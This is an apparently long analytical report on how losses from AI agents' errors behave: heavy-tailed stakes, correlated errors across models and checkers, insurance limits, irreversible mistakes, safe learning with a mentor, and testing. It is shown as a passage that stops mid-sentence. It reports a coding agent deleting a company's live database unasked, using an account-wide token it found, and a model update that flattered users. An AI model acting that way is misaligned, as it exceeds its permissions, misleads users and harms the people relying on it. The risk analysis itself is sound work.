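When the tail exponent α is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite unless something limits the size of losses, because each tenfold range of sizes adds at least as much to the average as the range below it. When the average is finite, the largest losses, a fraction q of the total number, account for q^(1 − 1/α) of the total amount lost. The table gives losses as multiples of the smallest.

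| Tail exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Share of total from the largest 1% | Chance of a loss above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 5% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 66% | 1 in 2,000 |

Suppose a company connects its AI agents to more consequential systems, and the tail exponent of its losses falls from 2 to 1.1 while the smallest loss stays the same. The median loss rises by only a third, but the average rises 5.5-fold. The error rate would have to fall by 82% to keep the expected loss unchanged. If errors halve every 7.2 months, as METR's data imply at k = 0.6, an 82% reduction takes about 18 months.

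Anthropic's freelance-price estimates for coding sessions could not reveal such a shift.

### Why past losses usually understate the average

With a tail exponent of 1.1, the true average loss is 11 times the smallest possible loss. Losses more than about 92 times the smallest possible loss account for 64% of that average, but half of all records of 100 losses contain none that large. If the largest loss in a record is 92 times the smallest possible loss, the record's average will be about 4.9 times the smallest possible loss, less than half the true average.

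More data improve the estimate only slowly. In a record of 10,000 losses, the largest is typically about 6,000 times the smallest, and the average is about 7, still more than a third below the true average. With a tail exponent of 2, by contrast, a typical record of only 100 losses gives an average within 3% of the true one.

The average loss in a company's single record will probably be below the true expected loss, because only a few records include an enormous loss. Those few have averages so far above the expected loss that they balance all the others, so the average is still unbiased in the statistical sense.

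Fitting a Pareto curve to the whole record avoids relying on the largest loss, but the estimated average is then very sensitive to the exponent. With 100 losses and a true exponent of 1.1, the estimated exponent has a standard error of about 0.11. The implied average is 5.8 if the estimate is one standard error too high (1.21) and infinite if it is one standard error too low (0.99). Better AI makes the average harder to estimate, since a company whose agents err a tenth as often needs ten times as many decisions to collect the same number of losses.

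### How a limit on losses changes the average

Suppose that no loss can exceed a ceiling, H, and that losses below H keep their Pareto shape. The average is then finite for any tail exponent. At an exponent of 0.5 it has a simple form:

Average loss = √(m × H)

If the smallest loss is $1,000 and the largest possible loss is $10 million, the average loss is $100,000. If the company lets the system affect up to $1 billion, the average rises to $1 million. Raising the limit a hundredfold therefore raises the expected loss tenfold, even though the system errs no more often and small losses remain far more common than large ones.

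How much the limit matters depends on the tail. The next table shows the effect of raising the limit from 10,000 to 1 million times the smallest loss.

| Tail exponent | Change in average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | Almost none |
| 1.1 | Rises 24% |
| 0.74 | Rises about 3.5-fold |
| 0.5 | Rises 10-fold |

When the exponent is below 1 and the limit is far above the smallest loss, the average stake grows roughly as H^(1 − α). If the exponent is 0.5 and the limit doubles every year, the average stake doubles every two years. In the growth condition, this has the same effect as giving the system steadily more valuable work, even if its everyday tasks never change.

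### When many copies fail at once

A very large loss can also be made up of many small losses that happen together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making an error on a given day. The expected number of errors per day is 1 whether the copies fail independently or all at once.

| | Copies fail independently | Copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
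| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without errors | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm, if proportional to errors | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm, if it grows with the square of errors | About 2 | 1,000 |

The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so the last row is 0.999 + 1 = 1.999 for independent copies. For copies that fail together, it is 1,000² multiplied by a 1-in-1,000 chance, or 1,000.

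Harm can grow faster than the number of errors when the victims of one failure rely on others to help. If one hospital's scheduling system fails, nearby hospitals can take its patients, but if every hospital's system fails on the same day, none can take another's patients. The square of the number of errors is only an illustration of this faster growth.

Shared errors sometimes reduce expected harm. If one investigation and one repair fix every copy, harm may grow more slowly than the number of errors. If harm grew with the square root of that number, expected harm would be about 0.77 for independent copies and 0.03 for copies that fail together.

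Errors don't have to coincide perfectly to matter. If n copies each have error rate p, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies:

Expected square of the number of errors = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) + (np)²

For the 1,000 copies, a correlation of 0.01 raises the expected square from 2 to 12, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 102.

### How often language models share errors

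Copies of one model share more errors than different models do, but the errors of different models are still substantially correlated. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated samples from one model and 0.42 between those of different models with similar accuracy. For numerical guesses by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models.

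Models that fail on the same question also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

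Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A faulty answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake, which could explain part of the pattern among accurate models.

The link with accuracy appears in newer models too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. In that test, adding a model from a second leading company therefore gave little extra independence, while adding a less capable model gave much more, with some loss of accuracy.

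Not every comparison fits this pattern. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Claude's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the eight weaker performers had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.77 when GPT-4o is included. The range it gives for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research on different questions.

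A model checking another model's work catches fewer errors when both tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose an agent and its checker are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 10% of the agent's errors. With a correlation of 0.42, it would miss 48%. Making both models more accurate would then help less than expected, because even if each were wrong on only 0.1% of cases, the checker would still miss about 42% of the agent's errors at the same correlation.

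Adding more checkers soon stops helping. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against the correct answer.

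### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Most of these studies compare models two at a time, which cannot show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two of them have uncorrelated errors. With these same pairwise results, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of questions (if the number of wrong models is always one or three) or never (if it is always zero or two).

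Chen therefore measured directly how often models all fail on the same problem. All 67 models tested, from 21 developers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%.

He explains the gap with a common-shock model. With probability π, a question defeats every model. Otherwise each model errs independently with probability a. For n models:

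Chance that all are wrong = π + (1 − π) × aⁿ

Suppose all the models fail together in 0.1% of cases (π), and each fails independently in 1% of the rest (a). One model is then wrong 1.1% of the time, two are both wrong 0.11% of the time, and three are all wrong 0.1001% of the time. Adding the second model removes 90% of the failures, but adding the third removes only about 9% of those that remain. If all their errors were independent, three models that are each wrong 1.1% of the time would fail together about once in 750,000 cases, rather than about once in 1,000.

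The evidence for this floor is limited because it comes from only seventeen problems, and a wrong answer key or a grading program that rejected correct answers would produce the same pattern. How often all models fail together also depends on the form of the question. Chen found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, probably because some model usually guesses correctly. When he removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model tested failed on 10 of them. Delegated work seldom comes with answer options, so the second result is probably the better guide.

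In all these studies, every model answers the same question, but copies of an agent usually handle different cases. If 1,000 copies process unrelated invoices, they will mostly err separately. The measured correlations matter when many copies meet the same situation, such as a new tax form or a sudden fall in share prices, or when the model itself changes. In 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and reinforce some of their delusions, and OpenAI reversed the update a week later. Trout and colleagues cite this as a flaw that one provider could pass to every application built on its model.

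### Evidence from cyber losses

Nobody has recorded enough AI losses to estimate their tail exponent. The closest evidence comes from other failures of shared software. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) examined cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Using a language model to group claims with a common cause produced over 150 events with at least two victims each. Four were known catastrophes, including the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to security software disrupted many companies at once.

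Insurance payouts don't include losses above policy limits, so Henderson and colleagues measured an event's size by the number of organisations that made claims, weighted to correct for years with less data. A Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.74 was a plausible fit. An event ten times as large was only about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size would add about 1.8 times as many victims as the step below it. If losses followed the same curve without limit, their average would be infinite.

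However, the exponent describes the number of victims, not the dollars lost. If doubling the number of victims raises the total loss by less than about 67%, the exponent for dollars is above 1 and the average loss is finite. This is quite possible, since Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that larger data breaches cost less per record. They also could not rule out two distributions with thinner tails, a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff. Both fitted slightly but not significantly better than the pure power law.

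Their extrapolation to catastrophes is very uncertain. If the largest event in the data cost $2 billion, they expect a $200 billion loss about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They also expect an event ten times the size of the largest about once every 28 years, whereas an earlier catalogue of cyber catastrophes contains nine events of that size in 28 years if the largest recent event cost $1 billion. But 82% of the catalogue's losses came between 1998 and 2004, so the rate of very large events seems to have fallen since then.

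These results may not apply directly to AI mistakes. Three of the four catastrophes were attacks, and attackers, unlike people or systems that make honest mistakes, look for targets that will spread the damage. The CrowdStrike outage is a closer parallel because it was an accident that reached many customers through one supplier. It ranked third of all the events by weighted number of victims, so accidents can at least be among the largest losses.

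### What insurers make of shared models

Insurance depends on losses that mostly occur separately, so that premiums from many customers can pay for the few who suffer a loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that ordinary errors, such as invented facts, meet the usual conditions for insurance, but that the failure of a model shared by many policyholders does not, because the losses would arrive together and have no clear maximum. Customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover those losses. None of the products they examined covers the combined losses across policyholders from such a failure.

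Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a shared failure occurs with probability q, and that each policy then has an average loss of S instead of its ordinary average, I. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches:

q(1 − q) × (S − I)²

If a shared failure has a 1% chance of occurring (q), and the expected loss per policy is $10,000 when it occurs (S) and $100 when it doesn't (I), the overall expected loss is $199 per policy. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy never falls below about $985, even with a million policies. Without the shared failure, it would shrink towards zero as the number of policies grew.

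The market is concentrated enough for this to matter. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the models behind over 80% of deployments. They also give three reasons a fault might not spread so far. Each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from another company, and developers replace much of the technology every few months, which removes old faults. A backup is most useful in an outage, which everyone notices, and much less useful when the first model gives a plausible wrong answer, because nothing prompts the switch.

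These analyses explain how AI losses could become heavy-tailed, but they don't show that this has happened. Leung and colleagues say that a provider's failure that caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market would count against these analyses. They found no published figures on how often policyholders claim for AI losses or how much they claim. Two of the specialist insurers had been selling AI cover for less than two years, and Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, does not publish its losses for that product.

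Estimates of the cost of even a well-known event can differ by a factor of ten or more. The catalogue that Henderson and colleagues use lists the CrowdStrike loss at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. Such large uncertainty about the biggest losses can considerably change the estimated tail exponent.

Theory cannot supply the missing evidence either. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a toy model that produces Pareto-like losses when some property of an AI system drifts past a critical threshold. In its main example, the damage grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so very large losses are common only if the property often takes extreme values. The model gets its heavy tail by assuming that it does, without data to support the assumption.

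### Why AI losses might have thinner tails

Companies can limit the stakes of the decisions they delegate to an agent, and these limits reduce expected losses more when the stakes have a heavier tail. Suppose stakes follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1,000 and has a tail exponent of 1.1, and the agent is equally likely to err on any decision. If the company sends every decision above $100,000 back to its staff, they receive only 0.6% of decisions, but the agent's expected loss falls by 63%. With an exponent of 2, which means a lighter tail, the same rule would cut the expected loss by only 1%.

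Xu and colleagues tested a more selective version of this idea on records of 1,000 coding tasks an AI agent had carried out. Their system scored each action by how hard it would be to undo and how much it could affect, among other things, and called for a review when the review's expected saving exceeded its cost. Reviewing 19% of the tasks this way cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers had to review 51% of the tasks to achieve the same reduction.

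Xu and colleagues assigned hypothetical dollar losses to the agent's real actions, using fixed rules based on public incidents, because no history of completed insurance claims exists for AI agents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels in an audit, which supports the rules but does not confirm the size of the losses. The approach also requires agents with a defined role and restricted permissions. Xu and colleagues advise against ordinary insurance for agents that can set their own goals.

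Limits work only if they apply to the right quantity. A cap on each transaction does not cap the total, as Knight Capital found when its software placed a very large number of orders. Capping each agent's losses has the same problem when many agents fail together, since 1,000 agents that can each lose $10,000 can lose $10 million in a shared failure. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently restrict AI policies to tens of millions of dollars and often exclude failures of the underlying model. These restrictions limit what the insurer pays, but the rest of the loss still falls on the customer or the people harmed.

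People also react once a large failure becomes visible. During the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers as word spread. Henderson and colleagues suggest that such reactions make their own worst-case estimates too pessimistic. But these reactions take time, and they are less likely to help when agents act within seconds or when the errors look like normal work.

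A company may raise these limits as its agent makes fewer mistakes. In the example with a tail exponent of 1.1, raising the limit from $100,000 to $10 million would increase the agent's expected loss by 63%, and the error rate would have to fall by 39% to offset the increase.

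## When a mistake cannot be undone

The average loss summarizes a risk fairly when whoever bears the loss can carry on afterwards. An error is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects at an acceptable cost, and the worst irreversible errors also end the activity whose earnings would have covered the losses. A company that loses all its capital, or the only copy of its customers' records, may go out of business before it can make better decisions.

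### Why survival chances multiply

Suppose a company's AI agents cause recoverable losses that average $100,000 a year. Over 50 years the losses add up to about $5 million, and good years offset bad ones. Suppose instead that each year brings a 1% chance of an error that destroys the company. It lasts 50 years only if it gets through every one of them, so the yearly chances multiply:

Chance of surviving 50 years = 0.99^50 = 60.5%

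Better decisions can improve the odds for the years ahead, but they can't reverse a failure that has already happened.

Some chance of ruin can still be acceptable. Suppose delegation raises the company's growth from 3% to 5% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of ruin. Without delegation, the company is 4.4 times its original size after 50 years. With delegation, it has a 60.5% chance of being 11.5 times its original size and a 39.5% chance of being gone, so its average size is 6.9 times the original.

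An investor with small holdings in hundreds of such companies would want them all to delegate, because the investor receives close to the average outcome. The founder of one company gets a single outcome and might reasonably refuse. The investor's advantage depends on the companies failing separately, and disappears if they all rely on the same AI model and one error ruins them all.

### The chance of ever failing

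The yearly hazard rate is the chance of an irreversible error in the coming year, given none so far. When this rate is small, it is roughly the number of decisions per year times the chance that any one decision causes such an error. Suppose the hazard rate starts at h and falls at a continuous rate d, which is the rate at which irreversible errors become rarer minus the rate at which the number of decisions per year grows. Suppose also that the propagation probability is constant.

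Multiplying the survival chances of many short intervals amounts to adding up their hazards. After t years the cumulative hazard is:

Cumulative hazard = (h/d) × (1 − e^(−dt))

The chance of surviving that long is e raised to minus the cumulative hazard. If d is positive, the cumulative hazard approaches h/d as time passes, so:

Chance of ever failing = 1 − e^(−h/d)

The table uses a starting hazard of 1% a year.

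| Yearly change in the hazard | Chance of failing within 20 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Falls 10% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Falls 2% | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Constant | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| Rises 2% | 22% | 96% | 100% |

A hazard that falls by 2% a year looks much like a constant hazard over 20 years, but only the constant hazard makes eventual failure certain.

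The ordinary growth condition includes the stake, but this one does not, because a company that loses everything cannot lose more than that. The outcome depends on volume and the error rate. It also depends on the starting level of the hazard, whereas in the ordinary condition the starting level has no effect on whether losses rise or fall. If the hazard declines 2% a year, a company that starts at 1% has a 39% chance of ever failing, and one that starts at 0.1% has a 4.9% chance.

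Stakes can still matter indirectly, because as an agent gains access to more important systems, a larger share of its errors could ruin the company. If errors become 12% rarer each year but that share grows by 10% a year, ruinous errors become only about 3% rarer each year.

A falling hazard does not always prevent eventual failure. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and drops to half of that after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on. The cumulative hazard then grows without limit, so failure is certain eventually, though it may take a very long time. The chance of failure is 21% over a century and 37% over a thousand years. Failure is also certain eventually if the error rate levels off above zero while volume stays constant.

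The measured trends for AI imply that the hazard could either fall or rise, depending on how fast volume grows. Suppose irreversible errors halved every 7.2 months, as METR's data imply for errors in general when k is 0.6. If volume doubled every 8.3 months, like pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, the hazard would fall by about 15% a year, and a company that started at 1% a year would have a 6% chance of ever failing. If volume doubled every 5.6 months, like the usage index that Trout and colleagues built, the hazard would double about every two years, and the same company's chance of failure would pass 50% within ten years. Neither trend is likely to last that long, and nobody has measured how fast irreversible errors are becoming rarer.

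### Learning when some mistakes are final

A hazard usually falls because someone learns from experience, and most mathematical guarantees about learning assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. The guarantees concern regret, the gap between the learner's performance and that of a reference policy. An algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so that average regret per decision tends to zero.

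For example, an algorithm might make 100 errors in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a success by the usual standard. But if each error has an independent 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of survival falls from 37% after the first 10,000 decisions to about 1 in 23,000 after the first million.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore change the learner's objective to maximising the product of its payoffs. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The learner never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can instead ask a mentor to demonstrate what to do, as an AI doctor might ask a supervising doctor. Regret is now the mentor's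 overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The aim is to bring total regret to zero, not just the average per decision.

The learner also needs some way to apply one answer to other cases. The model assumes that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action in the current one:

Loss of safety ≤ L × distance between the two situations

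L is a constant that limits how fast safety can fall as situations become less alike.

In the general case, even with help from a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe, the learner's worst-case chance of causing one approaches 100% if the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls to zero.

The proof constructs an environment in which knowing the safe action in one group of situations gives no clue to the safe action in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, each with one safe action out of two. A learner makes a million decisions, spread evenly over the groups, and asks for help 1,000 times. At best it knows what to do in 1,000 groups. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If L is 1 and the situations lie along a line of length 1, an average mistake has only a 1-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But with so many mistakes, the learner's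 chance of avoiding a catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

Real mentors are usually more predictable than that. A reviewer might approve every payment below a fixed amount, in which case a few answers roughly reveal the limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that asking can safely become rare if the mentor's rule belongs to a known set of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set contains a rule to match every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the set of possible payment limits. The proof requires the VC dimension to be finite and the situations not to be too concentrated in a few places. The second requirement is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

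The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and asks for help on some decisions at random to find out which rules match the mentor. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every recorded case in which the mentor took that action. The random requests limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check keeps each mistake small. As the planned number of decisions grows, the added chance of catastrophe and the share of decisions that need help both approach zero.

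That result concerns only safety, which a learner could often achieve by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends it to learners that must also earn rewards, in environments where each action affects what happens next and nobody resets the learner after a failure. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and a learner on its own cannot tell which is which.

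Under some earlier definitions of success, a learner that chose Hell would still count as successful, because from then on it does as well as anyone could there. The extension compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows a separate path, so a wrong choice counts against the learner at every later step. Under similar assumptions about the mentor, the average shortfall in reward and the share of decisions that need help still approach zero. The learner needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but it must know the set of rules the mentor might follow.

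The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on how many questions the learner asks over T decisions grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constant factors, a learner making a million decisions would need help with up to 3% of them when n is 1 and up to 53% when n is 10. With ten million decisions, the 53% would fall only to 48%.

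Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, because an agent that doesn't notice a case is unusual won't ask about it. This requirement is probably the most serious obstacle for current AI agents. On one of the two benchmarks in the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

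Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining earns nothing and gives the learner no information. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on its first decision can have an infinite expected loss. A cautious algorithm can do well by acting only in situations close to familiar ones, and it accepts less familiar situations when more decisions lie ahead. But when every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to begin and does best to abstain every time.

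### When waiting is worth the cost

While an agent abstains, it may learn nothing, but its owners can often learn by testing it on copies of their systems or watching what happens to other users. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry showed that the chance to learn gives delay a value of its own. For example, a government that develops a wild valley cannot restore the wilderness, so waiting keeps both choices open. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action.

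Suppose an agent would save a company $1 million a year for the next five years. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it saves nothing and causes an irreversible loss of $20 million in its first year. Deploying it now is worth $2.5 million on average:

0.9 × $5 million − 0.1 × $20 million = $2.5 million

The agent therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of testing would reveal the flaw, waiting is worth 0.9 × $4 million, or $3.6 million. By waiting, the company gives up $0.9 million in expected savings to avoid an expected loss of $2 million.

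Waiting is justified only if testing has at least a 45% chance of finding the flaw. If testing could never find it, waiting would be worth only $1.6 million, and the company should deploy at once. The advantage of waiting also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the company could repair the damage for $5 million, deploying now would be worth $4 million, which is better than waiting.

Waiting can also reduce the chance of ever failing. Suppose a company has a starting hazard of 1%, fatal errors become rarer by 12% a year, and volume would grow by 10% a year. The company then has a 39% chance of ever failing. If it waits five years and then starts at the volume it had planned for today, its hazard starts at 0.55% and its chance of ever failing drops to 24%. This works only if the technology improves without the company's involvement. If the improvement comes from the company's own use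 of the agent, waiting only postpones the 39% risk.

Delay also causes losses, which can outweigh the value of learning. If the agent in the first example saved $3 million a year instead of $1 million, deploying now would be worth $11.5 million and waiting $10.8 million. Some losses from delay are also irreversible. A hospital that spends a year testing a tool that finds missed cancers may lose patients whom the tool would have saved. The OECD notes that spending on a policy can be irreversible too, for example when it pays for equipment with only one use.

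Arrow and Fisher therefore concluded only that an efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of the activity. Their result applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices. When the question is how much to commit, uncertainty does not always favour committing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. A company using AI agents can often avoid choosing between waiting and full deployment by delegating the reversible work first.

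### What makes an error recoverable

Whether an error can be undone depends at least as much on the systems around the agent as on the agent itself. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

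Abdelwahab gave an account of the incident for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, and used it to send a delete command through Railway's API. A person deleting the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deletion took effect at once and also made the backups appear unavailable.

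A Railway employee had already explained this difference to another customer who lost a database that month, describing such deletions as immediate and permanent in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). PocketOS was luckier. Railway's first replies suggested that PocketOS's data was gone too, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway then restored it, apparently in full. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also be reversible for 48 hours.

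The same mistake by the same agent could therefore have been a nuisance or a disaster, depending on a setting at the hosting company. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. That share also depends partly on the customers' systems, so it could change even if the AI stayed the same.

A delay helps only if someone notices the error before the delay ends. Suppose people are equally likely to notice an undetected error in any hour. If they take six hours on average, they catch 99.97% of errors within a 48-hour delay. If they take two days on average, they catch 63%, and if they take two weeks, only 13%. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but a few wrong digits in customers' records might go unnoticed until every backup contains them.

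Extra backups add no protection against a command that can delete every copy at once.

Making errors recoverable can reduce risk as much as a large improvement in the AI. If the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year, a company that can reverse 90% of its otherwise fatal errors cuts its chance of ever failing from 39% to 4.9%. Without that ability, the hazard would have to fall by 20% a year to get the same result. The gain disappears if the company responds by delegating ten times as many decisions.

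Losses that are individually recoverable can also become fatal when they accumulate faster than anyone can stop them. This nearly happened to Knight Capital in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that a technician copied new trading software to seven of Knight's eight servers but not the eighth, which still held obsolete code that no longer stopped when it had filled an order. In about 45 minutes, that server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

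Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. It had several chances to lose less. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but staff did not usually read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. When Knight tried to fix the fault, it removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began making the same error.

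If the loss built up evenly, an automatic halt after one minute would have limited it to about $10 million, even with the same faulty software. Finextra reports that investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that it later merged with Getco, another trading firm.

Knight had also had a cheaper warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake at the market open and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed the system responsible without considering broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Survivable errors like this one provide valuable information about fatal ones. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits learning from bad but not catastrophic experiences.

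### What one disaster reveals about its probability

A single loss cannot show how likely a failure was. Srivastava and Sah reached their 98% failure probability for Knight by treating an earlier figure for the loss, $440 million, as if it were the expected loss from a software release:

$440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

The $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost, and 0.9 is the chance that a failure would do harm. If the true probability of failure were 1%, the expected loss would be only $4.5 million per release.

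The mistake inflates the estimated value of safeguards. Srivastava and Sah estimate that closer oversight could have cut the chance of harm after a failure from 90% to 15%. That would save about $368 million per release if the probability of failure were 98%, but only $3.75 million if it were 1%. Some safeguards would be worth buying in either case. The SEC concluded that having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the disaster, and such a check would presumably cost far less than $3.75 million.

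Estimating the probability requires knowing how many similar releases went well. A company's own history is an especially poor guide to fatal errors, because any company still operating has never had one. If the yearly chance of a fatal error is 1%, 90% of companies get through ten years without one. If the chance is 3%, 74% still do, and their records of fatal errors look the same as those of the safer companies.

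## How much testing shows that an error rate is low enough

A company that has never had a fatal error may have a safe system or may have been lucky. Testing can help tell which, but higher stakes require more of it. If the company tolerates an average loss of c per decision, it can accept an error rate of at most c/x on decisions with a stake of x. When the stake rises tenfold, the tolerable error rate falls tenfold, and the company needs about ten times as many test decisions to show that its system is good enough.

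### The rule of three

Suppose a system errs with probability p on each decision, independently of the others. Its chance of completing n decisions without an error is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, because at a higher rate the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing an error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%. Showing that an error rate is below one in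 a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion.

The table applies the rule to a company that tolerates an average loss of $10 per decision.

| Stake | Tolerable error rate | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

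If a person needs five minutes to check each decision, 300,000 of them take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

A system is likely to pass a test that allows no errors only if its error rate is well below the target. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 decisions without an error, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A single error in n decisions raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

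The rule gives a pessimistic upper bound on the error rate, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, and that comparisons are misleading when they mix estimation methods. For example, a new system that made 300 decisions without an error has an upper bound of 1%, so it would look worse than an old system with a measured error rate of 0.5%, even if it were better.

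### How fast stakes can rise

To keep the upper bound times the stake below c, a company needs (3/n) × x ≤ c, so:

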